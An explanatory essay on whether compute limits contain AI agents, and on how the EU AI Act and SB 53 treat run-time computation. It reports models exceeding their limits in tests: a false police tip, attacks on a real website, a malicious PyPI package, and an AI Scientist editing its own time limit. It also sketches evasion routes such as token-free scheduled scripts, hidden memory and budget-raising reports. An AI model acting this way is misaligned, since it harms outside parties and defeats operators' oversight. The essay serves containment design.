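In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) bases the case for limited resources on engineering practice rather than on proofs about AI systems. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service, for example, has to return a text quickly, using few resources. Acquiring more computers or preventing its own shutdown would only make it worse at this, so developers who optimise the service have no reason to produce that behaviour.

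Drexler argues that stronger optimisation, often thought to make AI more dangerous, can make it safer when the task is bounded. A car optimised for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if developers penalise computation during training, the system should lose abilities its task doesn't require, including the ability to work out elaborate plans with strange side effects. Developers can set this penalty well above the market price of computing, since its purpose is to shape the system. The argument only works if the objective is limited in time, space and scope, and also penalises unwanted effects on people.

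Drexler adds controls at the system's boundary. A system can't use information it never receives. Because computers store memory separately, an operator can also separate performing one task from learning across tasks.

Most of this argument concerns how developers train a system, so it doesn't apply to a limit on a finished one. If someone limits a general model to 10,000 tokens to translate a letter, the run is short, but the model can still write malicious code. Leading AI companies now sell general models that both translate and program, so the pressure to save computation has evidently not removed abilities that a given task doesn't need.

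Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, is also concerned that malicious people could misuse the services and that it is hard to make AI systems optimise for broadly beneficial outcomes. Drexler concedes the danger of misuse and warns that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent. He also concedes that people will want systems that plan and act in the world. Some of that work, such as running a business, has no natural stopping point.

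### Harm that takes only a few tokens

A compute limit can't prevent harm that a system does before reaching the limit. A 20-token command may be enough to delete a table of customer records. Generating that command takes 4% of the computation the model needs for a 500-token answer, so any cap that lets the model answer ordinary questions also lets it delete the table.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had submitted a false tip to a police website. The tip was marked as spam, but no practical token limit would have prevented the model from submitting it, because filling in a form takes so little computation.

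Some harms grow with the number of actions an agent takes, but tokens can be a poor measure of that number. Suppose an agent with a cap of 1 million tokens writes fraudulent emails of 300 tokens each. It can write about 3,300. If it instead writes a short script that inserts names from a list into one email, it can send a million emails using well under 1% of the cap. A mail server that accepts only 50 emails a day from the agent would limit both methods.

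Even when harm takes sustained work, a compute limit may conflict with the purpose of the run. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

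The evaluators wanted to find out how well the models could attack, and such tests often need large token budgets. A token cap low enough to protect the company would probably have made the test useless. Disconnecting the test environment from the internet would have protected the company no matter how many tokens the models used.

Anthropic says that the models never tried to go beyond their assigned exercises, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But when its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked it, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The operator therefore couldn't have relied on the model to make up for the missing barrier.

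### What remains after the run

Stopping an agent through its harness prevents further model calls but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. The Next Web reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where Python programmers download code. Such a package can do damage until someone removes it, even if the run that produced it lasted only minutes.

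An agent can also leave programs running. Suppose it uses its last 50 tokens to schedule a script to run every night. The script may use a lot of processor time but no tokens, so the agent's token count doesn't rise. If the agent has the password to a cloud account, it can run the script on a rented machine that the harness doesn't control. Stopping the agent then requires ending every program it started and cancelling its passwords.

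An agent can use stored information to continue its work in another run. Drexler's separation of tasks from memory suggests preventing this by erasing the agent's notes and files after each task. But the agent may also have posted text on a website or left a comment in a shared program. If a later run can read these, they serve as memory that the operator may not know about.

### Limits on what the agent may do

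Operators can instead limit an agent's permissions (the files it may change and the programs it may start), its network access, or its ability to take irreversible actions. The software can hold an irreversible action until a person approves it, or delay it long enough for someone to object. The table compares these measures with a compute limit.

| Harm | Limit on computation | Limit on permissions | No outside network | Hold on irreversible actions |
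|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting local records | Too late | Prevents it if the agent can't delete | No effect | Prevents it if the reviewer notices |
| Sending a false report | Too late | Prevents it if the agent can't submit forms | Prevents it | Prevents it if the reviewer notices |
| A long attack on an outside system | Prevents it if the cap is low enough | May remove the tools it needs | Prevents it | May miss it, since each step can look harmless |
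| A script that keeps running | Only if the limit covers the script | Prevents it if the agent can't start programs | Keeps it off other machines | No effect if starting a script needs no approval |
| Runaway use of computing resources | Prevents it | Helps if the agent can't start copies | Helps only with rented machines | Little effect |
| Dangerous instructions in an answer | Only if they take long reasoning to work out | No effect | No effect | No effect |

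A compute limit is the most direct remedy for runaway resource use. It may also help with dangerous answers, which the other measures don't prevent because the user, not the agent, carries out the instructions. It does nothing to prevent the first two harms in the table, but limits on permissions or a hold on irreversible actions can prevent them.

The other measures also have weaknesses. An agent that manages a database may need permission to delete records, and a person who has to approve 200 actions a day may stop reading them. The network barrier in Anthropic's tests failed because someone misconfigured it.

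Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks individual actions, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can therefore stop the first harmful step, which a token counter can't. However, it has to detect that the step is harmful, whereas disconnecting the network blocks all outside connections, harmful or not.

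### Systems that changed their own limits

All of these measures assume that the agent can't switch them off. In 2024, Sakana AI, a Japanese company, described a system called The AI Scientist, which used language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. In one run, when its experiments reached the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. In another run, it changed the script to start itself again, which created an endless loop.

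These incidents are weak evidence that the system was trying to escape control. The time limit seems to have been in the same file the system was asked to edit, and the published instructions did not forbid changing it. An inexperienced programmer might have done the same. But a limit in that file fails if the model changes it for any reason. Sakana AI recommended running the system in a sandbox. In the released software, the time limit is in a separate program that the model isn't asked to edit.

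The time limit also did not restrict other resources. In another run, The AI Scientist saved a copy of its network after every training update and used nearly a terabyte of storage.

Anthropic's 2026 review of its own tests found a related problem with access limits. In the tests that ran inside its sandbox software, no model had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to use. Models had exploited various mistakes in how people configured the sandbox, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. A model can therefore get past a restriction without altering it if the people who set it up left a gap.

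A person can also change a limit on the agent's behalf. Avilla raised the dollar cap on the market-survey agent so that it could finish, which was sensible for a survey. But if an operator raises the cap whenever an agent reports that it is nearly done, the agent can in effect extend its own budget by making that report.

### When a limit adds containment

A compute limit makes a harmful system easier to contain only if the system can't access whatever enforces the limit. The counter that tracks compute use should run on a machine or account that the system has no password for, and the system's own report shouldn't be enough to get the limit raised. The software should also refuse further work if the counter fails, because otherwise crashing the counter would remove the limit.

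A compute limit has to cover everything that contributes to the same piece of work, including sub-agents, copies, later runs that use saved results, and the processor time of any program the agent starts. Otherwise, an agent that fails within one budget can continue in the next, and even independent attempts will often succeed eventually. However, a provider cannot count the work done on another provider's model.

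Finally, the harm has to require sustained work, and the limit has to be well below the amount needed. The attacks on AISI's simulated company network and on HAWK are the best examples so far, although the amount of work needed can fall as models improve.

If these conditions hold, a compute limit can support the other measures. An agent may need a lot of computation to find a gap in its permissions, and the limit restricts how long it can search. This helps little if the gap is obvious. An operator should therefore close the easy routes to harm first, then set the limit according to how much computation the remaining routes would take.

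## Do safety rules limit computation at run time?

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, both now in force, single out the most capable AI models. Neither law limits how much computation a model may use once it is in service. Both use computation only to decide which models need extra scrutiny, and they count the operations that went into training. A company can therefore raise a model's token budget a thousandfold after release without bringing the model any closer to the legal threshold.

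### Thresholds on training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses three rules of this kind.

| Rule | Operations in training | What follows above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The provider must assess and reduce "systemic risk" | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report to the government | Rescinded |
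| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents | In effect since January 2026 |

The European figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, but they did not roll back any rules already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A week later, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

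The threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets lighter reporting duties for developers with less than $500 million in revenue and a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes duties to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, none of which limits use.

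The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that providers have to count the computation that improves a model before deployment, but not the computation the model does for its users. If a company trains a model on private text written by another model, it must include the forward passes that produced the text. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

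Adding run-time computation to the total would not help much. Ignoring attention, a model with 100 billion active parameters does about 10¹⁹ operations in a run of 50 million tokens, or a millionth of the European threshold. But that run may be long enough for the model to complete an attack that it could not finish in a shorter one. Forethought adds that a training threshold classifies a model once, whereas if the threshold included run-time computation, the classification would depend on how each customer uses the model.

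### How much training can run-time computation replace?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote both the essay that Forethought published in February 2025 and the later report. The essay offers a rule of thumb, in which an "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra run-time compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and then gives it 10,000 times the usual computation on each task. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ operations. That would exceed every threshold in the table, but none would apply to this model because its training used too little computation.

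The essay warned that this could break the whole approach. The later report says only that it complicates matters, because extra computation often stops helping and the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. As evidence that the useful range is growing, Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

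*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the idea on public benchmark results. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Such a ban would fail if run-time computation could easily replace training.

The calculation has three steps:

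1. Group models by their estimated training compute.
2. Within each group, sort the results by the number of tokens used and average the ten best scores in each range.
3. Find how many tokens each group needs to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of PhD-level science.

Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens for this score, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude in training costs about 1.4 orders at run time, or a factor of 25. But the published token counts give

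log₁₀(1,600,000 / 111,300) ≈ 1.16

which is a factor of 14. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

The 1.4 also matches the exchange rate in Ord's rule, since 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43, but the two sources differ on how far extra tokens can make up for less training. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off in every period studied, and that models with more training do better at any given number of tokens. On that evidence, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations couldn't reach the level of one trained with 10²⁷ just by using more tokens.

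This is fairly good evidence about exam questions but weak evidence about agents. GPQA-Diamond has about 200 questions, and the token counts cover the whole test, so the less trained models used at most about 8,000 tokens per question. In AISI's cyber tests, some models were still improving at 100 million tokens on a single task. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, and the groups contain models that differ in age and training method as well as training compute.

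Counting tokens may also overstate the computation the exchange requires. Under the usual rule for efficient training, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so each token takes about a third as many operations. If that held here, 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many operations.

A comparison of two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, holds more of these factors constant. OpenAI released them on the same day and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that extra training matters most on the harder tests, which would help a threshold cover the most dangerous models.

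A training threshold is still a reasonable first filter, but it can miss capable models. In *The Inference Gap*, a poster for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Caparelli Piochi notes that DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, about a third of the European threshold. Ord points out that EU law allows the Commission to designate a model based on its capabilities, while SB 53 has no such provision.

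Companies can also use run-time computation to train the next model. They let a model reason at length, train a successor to give the same answers directly, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla considers this the greater challenge to thresholds. The Commission's counting rules do cover this reasoning if the resulting text stays private. Ord worried that a company could avoid oversight by keeping the improved model in-house, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may apply to unreleased models too.

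### What Europe asks about run-time computation

The closest thing to a run-time rule is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Providers who follow it must consider the computing resources available at run time when they assess a model's risks. They must also choose trigger points for quick extra evaluations, which can be based on run-time compute, as well as on time, training compute or user access. They may also have to repeat the full risk assessment if a larger run-time budget materially changes what the model can do.

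For full evaluations, the Code expects testers to make a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities, for example by adapting how much computation it uses at run time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies report about these efforts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests.

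These provisions require providers to consider large budgets and test for them, but don't stop providers from offering them. Companies' published safety frameworks seem to work the same way, tying safeguards to the results of capability tests, although a company could apply undisclosed limits. The token caps in commercial products do limit computation, but providers can change them whenever they like.

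These checks need staff, and the EU unit that evaluates models has 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code will also remain the main basis for judging compliance for some time, because by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested formal standards for general-purpose models, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

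### Declaring a budget

Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select for one call to the model. Providers would have to run their dangerous-capability evaluations at that maximum. An auditor could compare the declaration with signed technical specifications and usage logs.

This would prevent a company from testing a model at 10,000 tokens and selling it at 100,000. However, a maximum per call doesn't limit the whole task. According to the poster itself, a single task can involve hundreds of calls, and tests of one call miss what agents do. A better declaration would cover the whole task, including sub-agents and saved work, but the customer may be the only one who knows which calls belong to the same task.

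A provider could also switch to a model that does more computation per token without changing the declared number. If the provider keeps the logs, an auditor needs an independent record to compare them with, such as bills or data from the chips. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't control the budget. Under the proposal, such models would need only a statement in their documentation.

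### Counting actions instead

Osogami thinks regulators should not use run-time computation as their measure. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives four reasons:

- Researchers know much less about how capability grows with run-time computation than with training.
- Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other.
- It is often unclear where one run ends, because an agent can store results and use them later.
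- An agent that keeps learning can turn a long calculation into a quick habit, so its use of computation falls while its ability stays the same.

Osogami would instead limit the number of actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene. A developer would send the regulator a list of permitted actions, the maximum number the agent may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An agent could take T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

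That evidence would be hard to collect. With ten permitted actions, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 actions, and a million test runs would cover at most one in 100 trillion of them. Raising the limit from 10 actions to 1,000, one action at a time, also requires assuming 990 times that one more action makes little difference.

The developer chooses what counts as an action, which makes the limit easy to get around. "Run this program" could be a single action even if the program sends a million emails. Osogami answers that an agent with such an open-ended set of actions isn't ready for deployment, but that standard would exclude most coding agents now in use. A company could also satisfy the rule by having a person approve everything without reading it. Osogami acknowledges that no solution exists yet for agents that end up working together by chance.

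Osogami suggests that the agent could enforce the limit itself by counting its actions and shutting down when it reaches the maximum. A counter in the harness would be safer, and an inspector could test it without understanding the model. The proposal's main advantage is that outsiders can observe an agent's actions more easily than its hidden reasoning.

### Testing at realistic budgets

Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, makes a more modest proposal in the talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. Evaluators would publish a curve of performance against computation instead of one score, and companies would account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, which set out how they handle dangerous abilities. AISI already runs tests of this kind, so the method works for at least some tasks.

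Companies could do most of the testing themselves, and an institute with access to the model could repeat part of it. The results would depend on which test conditions count as realistic. A company that stops testing at 1 million tokens may find no danger where a well-funded attacker would find some at 100 million. It could also make the performance curve look flat by using a poor harness, and readers who see only the graph would probably not notice. A rule could require testing to continue until performance levels off, but that might never happen within an affordable budget.

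### Preferring written reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, addresses the computation inside a model in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends that, all else equal, companies prefer architectures that have to write out long reasoning. It says this preference should last until other methods can reveal as much about what a model is thinking.

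This is the only one of the four proposals that would restrict hidden computation, and it is also the least binding. The brief says that other considerations may override its recommendations, and a new design's lower cost or greater capability would usually be such a consideration. The brief sets no maximum depth and assigns no outside body to check compliance. A limit could be set using opaque serial depth, as Redwood Research has proposed. Even then, a company could keep an approved architecture and train the model to do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The Forum also recommends published tests of how easily people can monitor a model, which could reveal such a change.

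### How aviation sets its limits

Aviation regulators leave the applicant to work out how quickly each flight software function must respond, rather than setting one time limit for all flight software. The applicant then has to show, under guidance such as AMC 20-193, that the software has enough time on the actual processor, and may have to repeat part of this work after a change.

An AI rule could take the same form. The provider would choose a compute budget for each task, show that the harness enforces it across sub-agents and later sessions, test the model at that maximum, and test again before raising it. Inspectors could check the enforcement with existing methods, because the harness is ordinary software. The European Code already includes something like the retesting, because a larger budget that materially changes a model's abilities can require a new full assessment. But it doesn't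 require the provider to set a maximum.

Any particular limit would still be much harder to justify than in aviation, where engineers can calculate from the physics of an aircraft how late a control signal may arrive. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how many tokens a general-purpose model can safely use.
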